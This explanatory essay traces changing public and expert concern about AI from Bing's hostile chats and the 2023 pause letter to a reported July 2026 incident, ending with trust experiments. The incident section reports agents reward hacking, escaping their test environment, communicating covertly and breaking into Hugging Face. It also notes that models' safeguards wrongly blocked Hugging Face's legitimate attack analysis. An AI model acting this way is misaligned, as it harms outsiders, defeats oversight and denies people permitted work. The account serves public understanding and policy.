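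The question does not cover people's reasons for concern. McClain and Park (2026) point out in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that job loss was already one of the main reasons in 2021. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, although overall concern hardly changed. According to *Americans are split on whether AI will help or hurt* (2025), more Americans also expected AI to hurt than to help when it comes to privacy, bias and the spread of misinformation.

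None of this measures fear of losing control of AI. YouGov's British poll on the most likely causes of human extinction comes closer, and the share choosing robots or AI rose by 10 points in 2023. There is therefore strong evidence that ordinary people became more worried about AI, but weaker evidence, from a different country, that they became worried about losing control of it.

### Bing's hostile conversations

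In February 2023 Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and some testers soon received hostile replies. "You have tried to deceive me, confuse me, and annoy me", it told one tester, adding, "I have been a good Bing" (quoted in Newman, *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI*). Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published a long conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. GeekWire reported that the encounter unsettled him so deeply that he could not sleep. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan recalls that the chatbot, also known as Sydney, threatened to kill an Australian philosophy professor.

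Bing was both fluent and visibly alien. Facebook's bots had seemed strange because their English broke down, but Bing's English was excellent, and people were disturbed by what it wrote. A threat in good English is easier to understand than "to me to me to me", and it suggests a motive. People's fear depended on both the fluency and the strangeness, so the episode cannot separate the effects of the two.

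Microsoft gave a less dramatic explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post published a week into the test. The company said the trouble tended to arise in sessions of 15 or more questions. The model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft also reported that 71% of users had given the chatbot's answers a thumbs up, and it described people's use of it for "social entertainment" as a sign that the product was finding a market.

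Two days later Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. It said this would affect few people, because the vast majority found what they wanted within five exchanges. The limit made the hostile conversations much harder to produce, but didn't change how the model reacted to a long argument. It was still a better precaution than it may have seemed at the time, since some of the most worrying later reports, of chatbots feeding users' delusions, also involve very long conversations. Within days Microsoft raised the limits to six exchanges per session and 60 per day, and it planned to raise the daily limit to 100.

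Some users were angry that Microsoft had intervened and complained that it had "lobotomized her", according to TechYes' *Microsoft bing ai edge chatbot conversation limits*. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had shown similar concern for a fluent and much friendlier system in June 2022, when he went public with his belief that Google's language model LaMDA was sentient and wanted respect. Google fired him a month later. In both cases, people worried about how a company was treating its chatbot rather than what the chatbot might do to them.

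### GPT-4 and the pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger language model, on 14 March 2023. Microsoft then confirmed that Bing had been running on a version of it. The public had now seen GPT-4 in two forms, first as an erratic search assistant and then as a polite and more capable ChatGPT. If only visible strangeness alarmed people, the second form should have calmed them.

The best-known call for caution came after the release of the courteous GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. The letter cited the broad ability of AI systems, which were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". It then asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda,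 automate all the jobs, develop minds that might replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation. Only the propaganda depends directly on fluent language, and the letter does not mention Bing.

The letter cites 12 books and papers for its claim that AI poses profound risks, and 11 of them predate ChatGPT. For its claim that AI had become competitive with humans, it cites two papers about GPT-4. The institute already had reasons to fear advanced AI, and GPT-4 convinced it that the matter was urgent.

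Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gave examples of harm a few days later. In one test, GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. In another case, a man killed himself after talking to a chatbot. Fluency mattered in both cases, but not in the third example, in which researchers showed that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons instead.

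Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, helped with the letter and gave his own reason for signing it. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that AI had crossed "a critical threshold" because machines could now hold a conversation and pose as people. His most immediate worries were that people would use this ability to manipulate voters and that a few companies or countries would gain too much power. He also wrote that nobody could guarantee that dangerous autonomous systems would not be developed in future, but he denied that the letter claimed GPT-4 would become one. He said he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

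This is the clearest statement from anyone involved that humanlike language prompted the call for caution. Bengio thought the language itself was dangerous because a machine that can pass for a person is useful to anyone who wants to deceive people. That danger exists even if the machine itself is benign.

### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. People took their warnings unusually seriously because they had helped invent the technology. Both had heard the arguments for worrying about loss of control years before they acted on them.

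In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about keeping control of advanced AI. He understood its arguments but felt little threat because the systems in his own laboratory were so incompetent. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some. But he grew more impressed over the next month or two and concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language, which he calls "completely unexpected".

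GPT-4 then showed visible progress in deliberate reasoning. Bengio had spent years working on the theory that neural networks would need new ingredients for this, and had argued for it in some of his papers. Yet GPT-4 had probably improved just because OpenAI used more computing power and more or better data. If no new idea was needed, he could no longer assume that human-level AI was a long way off. He revised his estimate for its arrival to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. TIME reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

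Hinton had also long known the basic argument. In 2015 he told the New Yorker that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones (Lambert, 2023, *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?*). But at the time he did not expect AI to match the brain before 2070. By early 2023 he thought it might happen within 5 to 20 years.

Language was part of the reason for Hinton's alarm. He was struck by the way Google's PaLM could explain jokes, and by ChatGPT's answers to brain-teasers, which he told Toronto Life (*Rage Against the Machine*) showed "way more reasoning than we thought these things could do". But Google had published the joke explanations in April 2022, more than a year before he raised the alarm, so they can hardly have been enough on their own to prompt it.

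The other part came from his research on AI that used less energy by learning more as the brain does, which worked worse than ordinary AI. Hinton decided he had underrated an advantage of digital systems. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a model, let each learn from different data, and then combine the adjustments so that every copy benefits from all of it. People cannot do this because no two brains are wired alike. They have to explain things to each other, and Bengio puts the speed of spoken language at 39 bits per second.

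A rough calculation shows how large the difference is. Hinton credits ChatGPT with about a trillion connections. If a computer stores each as 16 bits, passing on all their values takes:

- at the speed of speech: 16 trillion bits ÷ 39 bits per second ≈ 410 billion seconds, or about 13,000 years
- over a connection of 100 billion bits per second: 160 seconds

Most of those bits would matter little to any particular piece of knowledge, so the figures exaggerate how much faster machines learn. But they do show why Hinton came to think that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence. This argument would apply equally to a system that never produced a sentence.

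Hinton still treats language as central evidence. When Lambert asked for the strongest argument against his position, he answered that everything depended on whether ChatGPT understands what it says, and he thinks it does ("I do"). He also thinks language would give a hostile AI its power. In a talk covered in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he warned that models could learn manipulation from novels and Machiavelli, then persuade people to do what the models could not do themselves.

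LeCun had access to the same chatbots and was not alarmed. He argued that AI was still "missing something big", because babies and animals understand how the world works and language models do not. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in 2022 that people see agency even in inanimate objects and wrongly associate it with language. Experts' reactions to fluency depend on whether they think it is evidence of a more general ability.

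People may infer from fluent language that a system is capable, and they may also infer that it means well. The argument from false reassurance does not separate these inferences. Hinton and Bengio concluded that the systems were capable, but not that they meant well. Lambert noticed that Hinton talked about language models as if they were people throughout their conversation, but his comparisons were not reassuring. Hinton told Toronto Life to imagine a world run by two-year-olds, in which an adult would soon find ways to manipulate them into handing over power.

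### What politicians said they were responding to

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the US Senate questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and spoken by an AI clone of his voice. He asked what would have happened if the fake had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. Altman said one of his greatest concerns was that language models could persuade people and spread disinformation in one-to-one conversations. Humanlike language and its misuse were therefore prominent reasons for concern. Blumenthal also brought up Altman's older warning about the survival of humanity, but said his own biggest nightmare was the effect on jobs. Altman proposed a new agency to license the most capable models, which Congress did not create that year.

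Bengio testified to the same subcommittee in July and gave a different reason for urgency: leading researchers had revised their estimates of when AI would reach broad human abilities (Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*).

Between the two hearings, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not mention chatbots or propose a measure. The Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit that organised it, explained that experts had found it hard to voice such concerns. Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, followed by Altman and the heads of other leading laboratories, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Hassabis also signed, although Lambert describes him as convinced that the models of the time posed no threat. People could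 evidently support the warning because of where they thought AI was heading, without believing there was a dangerous mind behind ChatGPT.

The British government reacted quickly. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman and Hassabis in Downing Street on 24 May, and the government committed £100 million to an AI safety taskforce. In November it held an international summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and the EU were among those who signed a declaration. The signatories named highly capable general-purpose models as the source of concern and warned of deliberate misuse and of failures to keep AI under human control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also listed disinformation, but the reason they gave for concern was what the models could do across many fields, and no single incident prompted the declaration.

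The history of the European Union's AI Act helps separate concern about humanlike language from concern about ability. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, would have required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot. That rule directly addresses humanlike language and predates ChatGPT. The draft had no special rules for general-purpose models, but EU governments had been discussing some for about a year when they agreed on their version of the Act on 6 December 2022. ChatGPT had been released less than a week earlier, so it cannot have started that discussion.

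ChatGPT probably did strengthen the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for additional duties on developers of general-purpose models, and negotiators settled the final version that December. The Act defines a general-purpose model by the wide range of tasks it can perform competently. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model could meet both criteria without being a chatbot, but the models that met them in 2023 were language models.

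Humanlike language appears most clearly as a reason for concern in Bengio's explanation of his signature and in Blumenthal's demonstration. The formal documents put more weight on broad ability. Fluency may still have influenced them, since officials impressed by a chatbot might write about its capabilities rather than its fluency in a legal text.

### Other explanations for the alarm

Tens of millions of people could try a powerful AI system for themselves for the first time, and direct experience may have worried them whatever form it took. But a separate Pew survey in July 2023 found that only 18% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Concern also rose in every age group:

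| Age | More concerned, December 2022 | More concerned, August 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | +13 |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | +14 |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | +16 |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | +16 |

Young adults were the most likely to have used ChatGPT, yet their concern rose no more than older people's. Most people who became worried had probably heard about chatbots from the news or from others. Talking to ChatGPT may even have reassured its users while reports about it alarmed everyone else. In that case, both theories of fluency would be partly right. Checking this would require measuring the same people's concern before and after they began using a chatbot.

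The later surveys also don't fit well with the idea that using chatbots simply raises or lowers concern. Pew Research Center reports that more Americans now use chatbots, but the overall share who are concerned has stayed at about half since 2023. That share fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64 and rose from 42% to 55% among those under 30. The share of young adults who expect job losses also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, so the labour market may explain their growing concern better than how chatbots talk.

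The models' usefulness is a stronger rival explanation for the concern. Fortune (2023) attributed fears about jobs to the new models' ability to do many different tasks, including coding and drafting legal documents, and said that others saw this as a step towards AI that exceeds human intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-3 could already write fluent paragraphs in 2020, and only 37% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI the following year. Fluency alone had therefore not caused widespread alarm, though few people had seen GPT-3, and it was less fluent than its successors. The effects of fluency and usefulness are difficult to separate further because a chatbot needs good language for much of its useful work, such as drafting contracts.

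Organised advocacy helped direct the alarm. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, wrote the pause letter with advice from Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The AI researcher Jeff Clune called Hinton's departure from Google a "thunderclap". Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, talked with Hinton over dinner for two and a half hours, and officials in London, Brussels and Washington called or invited him. Hinton's authority may have moved politicians more than their own experience of chatbots did.

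Advocacy alone cannot explain the timing, because the institute had been warning about AI for years with much less effect. By the time of its 2023 campaign, journalists and politicians could try a chatbot on their phones. Hinton and Bengio also say they changed their minds partly because of what chatbots could do. Some of the influence credited to advocacy may therefore have begun with ChatGPT and GPT-4.

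Bing's strangeness looks less important for the lasting change in opinion. Neither Hinton nor Bengio gives it as a reason in these accounts, and the pause letter doesn't mention it, although the episode was widely reported and its timing fits. Later threats from chatbots also did not raise concern further. Arvan mentions that Microsoft's Copilot threatened a user with an army of drones in 2024, and that Google's Gemini told another to "please die", but the share of Americans who were concerned was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. Bing may still have mattered because it was the first such case.

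Pew's surveys can't show how much each cause contributed. Pew asked its question in December 2022 and not again until the end of July 2023. ChatGPT's spread, Bing's outbursts, GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's warning and the extinction statement all came between the two surveys, and no group of Americans was exposed to only some of them. An equally useful system that did not talk like a person would have allowed a better comparison, but none was on sale.

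Other countries provide a rough check. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern was lower than in the United States in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed in 2025. In South Korea, only 16% of adults were more concerned than excited, even though South Koreans have fluent chatbots too and had watched AlphaGo beat their champion. People's reactions to fluency must therefore depend a great deal on what they already hope or fear from technology, and on what their politicians and newspapers tell them about it.

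### Concern, adoption and investment

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, a record, while concern was rising. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, about 80 times the £100 million that Britain set aside for its safety taskforce. ChatGPT's abilities persuaded some people that AI was dangerous and others that it was worth a lot of money, and some people believed both.

Bengio thought that ChatGPT had also made companies less careful. He wrote that competition had become much fiercer and that less cautious firms now had an advantage. Hinton told Lazarus that Google had kept its own chatbots from the public for some time, but had to release them once Microsoft had OpenAI's technology. If they are right, the success of a fluent product increased the danger as well as people's awareness of it.

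Much of the response in 2023 was weak by comparison. No major laboratory halted its work because of the pause letter. The Canadian government introduced a voluntary code of conduct for companies, and the bill meant to make such rules compulsory lapsed in January 2025. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling AI more intelligent than people, then dissolved the team in May 2024.

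Some measures lasted and were well targeted. The EU's duties on the most powerful models are law, and Britain's taskforce grew into AISI, the institute whose researchers in 2026 caught five leading models trying to cheat. Britain set up no such body after AlphaGo, although its parliament was already worried about machines that could not explain themselves. The alarm of 2023 was therefore more productive than the reaction to AlphaGo's odd moves, but governments were also responding to systems that could do far more than play Go.

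## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do either. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models attacking an uninvolved party from start to finish on their own.

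AlphaGo had been strange but harmless, and ChatGPT was fluent and mostly well behaved. These agents reasoned and wrote to one another in English, but their actions looked nothing like a helpful assistant's. Some of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public could already use.

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face blamed an autonomous agent at the time but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI's own alarms went off only on 19 July. Its staff connected them to the break-in the next day, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

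The damage was modest. The agents obtained some internal datasets and passwords, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets. They also accessed an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, and a few accounts on other services.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. The company had deliberately reduced their safeguards to measure the most they could do. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, calls the behaviour misaligned and names four causes in the models: reward hacking (illustrated with the CoastRunners boat), persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a habit of adopting one another's goals.

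The agents' persistence shows in the tasks they discussed among themselves during the incident. The test had 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700 (93% ÷ 198 compared with 7% ÷ 700).

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents had already found the correct answers by cheating in other ways, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

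METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the intrusion. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents helped one another cheat and 700 of them joined the attack, but their actions rarely seemed intended to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program.

Much of this is easy to understand in human terms. Students cheat in exams, and people do things in a group that they would not do alone. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then carried on for the sake of the goal. Others called it "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. It is harder to imagine hundreds of people attacking a company for days over a test score, with nobody telling the examiner that some of the questions seemed impossible. The behaviour was alien mainly in its scale and lack of proportion,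 and the agents described it in plain language.

### Misconduct or poor containment

*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes three experts who disagreed about what had gone wrong. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety-testing company Apollo Research, called the hack a reason to take loss of control seriously. Peter Wallich, formerly of AISI, said people had often dismissed warnings about misaligned models as science fiction, and called the incident "a clear warning shot". But the cybersecurity researcher Jake Williams suspected a "control failure" in OpenAI's laboratory, and said the company's description of its test environment as highly isolated was either an excuse or marketing.

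Junade Ali, another security expert, also stressed containment, telling the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment* (2026) that an agent built for hacking had had indirect access to the internet. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) blamed the people in charge, calling the incident a "foreseeable governance failure" because OpenAI chose to build such a system, picked the test and deliberately switched off the safeguards. The security expert Marcus Hutchins thought OpenAI was partly showing off, and told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* that the company's statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

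OpenAI's August account contains evidence of faults in both the model and the containment. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and training rewarded some of these attempts. As for the containment, OpenAI had not switched on its usual monitoring of written reasoning for this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

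These explanations are compatible, because the intrusion required both a model that went beyond the limits of its task and a test environment that it could escape. Better containment would protect outsiders from this model during tests, but it would not make the model safe to use for work that requires internet access.

After the incident, OpenAI also measured how often a model attacked computer systems during this test under different conditions. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. This is good for ChatGPT's users, but it also means they see the model under the conditions in which it behaves best.

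Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs many agents at once. If it had applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have joined. Fewer might have, since the agents encouraged one another, but the attack on Hugging Face grew from the discoveries of a few agents. The hundredfold figure also comes from OpenAI, and the outside inquiry did not cover the company's safeguards.

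### What Congress proposed

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) names the intrusion as a reason for the bill and also cites the hacking abilities of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

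The intrusion did not prompt the bill, however. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before the public heard of any attack. The intrusion did give the sponsors a powerful example and perhaps better timing.

The bill is also poorly suited to the intrusion. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million the previous year. The intrusion began inside a test, and the main model involved was an internal prototype that had earned nothing. A shutdown order would also have been little use during the week when OpenAI did not know its agents had attacked anyone. The bill's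 requirement to report incidents might have been more useful if it had covered tests.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before this Congress ends in January. Otherwise he will have to introduce it again.

A second bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It too began earlier, as a draft published in June. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements in these areas. In November Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published a summary under which stricter state laws would survive, but Broadband Breakfast reported later that month that no new bill text had followed.

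Members of Congress responded to the intrusion more directly, in letters. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they asked why the test environment failed and why OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". OpenAI later acknowledged both weaknesses.

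The letter also raises a problem caused by caution. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American AI models, the models' safeguards, which were meant to stop attackers, blocked the work because it looked too much like hacking. The company had to use a Chinese model instead.

In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had opened the 2023 hearing with a fake of his own voice, wrote to Altman after the New York Times published new details about how the agents had concealed their operations. Republican Senator Josh Hawley also sent 16 questions that month and asked for answers by 1 October, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hawley said it was reckless of OpenAI to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. He aimed this criticism at the company's leadership, but also cited recent warnings that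 AI threatens human existence, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026).

| Text | Date | Does it name the intrusion? | Had work or debate begun earlier? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | The sponsors' statement does | Yes, the draft is dated 13 July | In committee in late November |
| Employees' letter on pacing AI | 28 July | No | Yes, the debate it joins had | A request to the US government |
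| House subcommittee letter | 31 July | Yes | No | Asked for a briefing |
| Blumenthal's letter | 9 September | Yes | No | Asked Altman for answers |
| Hawley's letter | September | Yes | No | Answers due 1 October |

None of these texts is a law. Covino and colleagues write that no federal rule requires companies to report on models they use only internally. They think the intrusion probably fell below the reporting thresholds of the state laws in California, Illinois and New York. The public therefore knows about it largely from what the companies chose to publish.

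### What AI companies and their employees did

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out a week after OpenAI's admission, with more than 1,200 signatures from people at leading AI companies. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They say they worry that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The letter, which thezvi reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, does not mention Hugging Face.

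The intrusion probably still helped the letter. One signatory from OpenAI wrote that "recent events" had shown the need to spend more on alignment, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports widespread alarm inside the companies. But the argument predated the intrusion. Anthropic had called for similar tools in research published in June. Its employees also signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, 9.8% compared with 3.3%. If the intrusion had been the main motive, one might have expected OpenAI's staff to sign at the higher rate, although Anthropic may simply attract more people who worry about AI.

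OpenAI made the most concrete changes. It shut down the main model involved and locked away its weights, the numbers that make it work. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, although some other research was slowly resuming. OpenAI has since released its more capable Astra models, so the pause was not a lasting halt.

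Some of the changes address the specific failures of July. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. Hugging Face replaced the stolen passwords and changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

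This caution had the right target, and much of it took effect within weeks, but it is less clear whether it was enough. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the models might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this at the time. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

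### Public opinion

There is little evidence yet of how the intrusion affected the public. Two days after OpenAI's admission, Lieu and Moran cited what they described as a recent poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut their AI systems down. Given that timing, most or all of the respondents had probably answered before they could have heard the news. The question was also about a remedy, which people can support without being worried, so the result does not show how worried they were.

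Pew last asked its question about concern and excitement in June, so its next survey will allow a better comparison, although other events since July could also have changed people's answers.

### Strangeness, harm and capability

Hobbhahn gave three reasons for alarm: no human was involved, nobody had intended the attack, and it did real harm. The agents also showed they could break into a well-defended company. People who became more cautious after July may have been reacting to how the models behaved, the harm they did to outsiders, or what they were capable of.

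The order of events gives a little evidence about whether the agents' strangeness affected the response. The details that make them seem most alien, such as their references to themselves as a "swarm", came out in August and September. By then Lieu and Moran had introduced their bill, the employees had published their letter and the House subcommittee had written to OpenAI, so the basic story of models that broke out and attacked another company was enough to prompt that first response. Only the senators' letters came late enough for the stranger details to influence them, and Blumenthal's letter suggests that the details did.

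The government was already worried about AI capabilities before the intrusion. Anthropic introduced its Mythos model in April, and the model's ability to find weaknesses in computer systems alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. In early June President Trump ordered a classified process for testing such abilities and invited companies to give the government early access to their models. Later that week the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for about two weeks. Kahn and Forlini call this a marked shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. But officials were more afraid of what people could do with the models than of what the models might do on their own.

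Covino and colleagues recall that Claude Mythos Preview had earlier broken out of its test environment but did not go on to hack anyone else. Kahn and Forlini write that the model's hacking ability alarmed officials, and their account doesn't mention the escape. After OpenAI's admission, by contrast, Congressman Ted Lieu warned of a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", in a post quoted by his office. This suggests that harm to an outsider helped shift the worry from hacking tools to control. But the escapes also differed in that a simulated user had told Mythos Preview to break out, while OpenAI's agents did so without being told to.

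A closer comparison comes from OpenAI itself, where in late May a team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and much the same conduct led to the attack in July. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of these early signs. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it within days but treated the problem as an ordinary security fault, and the tests resumed. OpenAI paused training only after the agents had attacked another company, and Altman called the attack the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

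The agents had been acting strangely for weeks in front of some of the people best placed to understand them, but OpenAI became more cautious mainly as the damage grew. This was partly due to poor communication, since the managers who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board. The public had no chance to react to the behaviour in May because OpenAI did not disclose it until August, when the attack on Hugging Face was already well known.

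## Experiments on humanlike design, trust and perceived risk

We can't tell from the July intrusion whether strangeness, capability or harm made people more careful. Experimenters can separate such causes by randomly assigning people to versions of one chatbot that differ only in how human they seem, then comparing how much each group trusts its version. If a humanlike manner falsely reassures people, those who get the most humanlike version should trust it most.

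### Four chatbots and a game for money

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the first, 1,100 people spent about four minutes chatting in their own language with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to pretend otherwise. Even so, 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% leaned towards calling it conscious.

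The figure for consciousness probably overstates what people believed. When participants were asked in an open question what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. About a third mentioned how the conversation flowed, and 22% how fast the chatbot replied. People may agree that a chatbot is conscious when asked about it directly, much as they agree that AI threatens humanity when a pollster suggests it.

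For the second experiment, the researchers used these answers to build four versions of the chatbot, which differed in presentation and sociability. They recruited 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The humanlike presentation had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language and replies of uneven length and speed, while the machine-like one had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral style. The sociable versions were warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the factual ones mostly kept to the subject. Each person used one version and rated how humanlike it was from 1 to 5. The table shows how much higher each version's average rating was than that of the least humanlike one.

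| | Factual | Sociable |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-like presentation | Baseline | +0.18 |
| Humanlike presentation | +0.20 | +0.39 |

Participants then played a game with 100 points each, which they could exchange for real money. They chose how many points to send to the chatbot, the researchers tripled that number, and the chatbot decided how many to give back:

participant's final points = 100 − points sent + points returned

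When a participant keeps 60 points and sends the chatbot 40, the 40 become 120. If the chatbot returns half, the participant finishes with 120 points, but if it returns nothing, the participant finishes with 60. Sending points is a bet that the chatbot will share, so the game is a good test of false reassurance.

People with the most humanlike version wrote more messages than people with the least humanlike one, but they did not entrust it with more money. The researchers express both comparisons as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary:

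d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The effect size (d) for messages was 0.25. If the numbers follow a bell curve, a random person in the humanlike group would write more than a random person in the other group about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For money, d was 0.002, which corresponds to about 50%.

A result near zero can also come from an experiment too small to detect an effect, so the researchers ran an equivalence test. They chose d = 0.20 as the smallest difference that would matter, then calculated how surprising the data would be if the true difference were at least that large in either direction. With about 600 people in each group, chance typically moves d by about 0.06. The measured d of 0.002 is more than three times that far from both 0.20 and −0.20, so the researchers could reject a difference that large in either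 direction. By the same rough calculation, they could not rule out an effect of up to about 0.1. If the amounts people sent had a standard deviation of 30 points (an invented figure), an effect of 0.1 would be 3 points out of 100.

This is the best evidence against the idea that humanlike touches make people trust a chatbot more, but the touches were small. The most humanlike version gained only 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and the researchers found no significant gain in Egypt, India or Japan. They had also told participants that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, and a friendly manner may reassure people less when they have just learned the system's goal. The researchers did this work at Google, which sells chatbots, but they have published their data.

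The averages may also hide differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a friend and report that they trusted it. In Japan, the humanlike presentation without the sociable manner made people less inclined to do any of these. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people who are used to humanlike machines may notice inauthenticity sooner.

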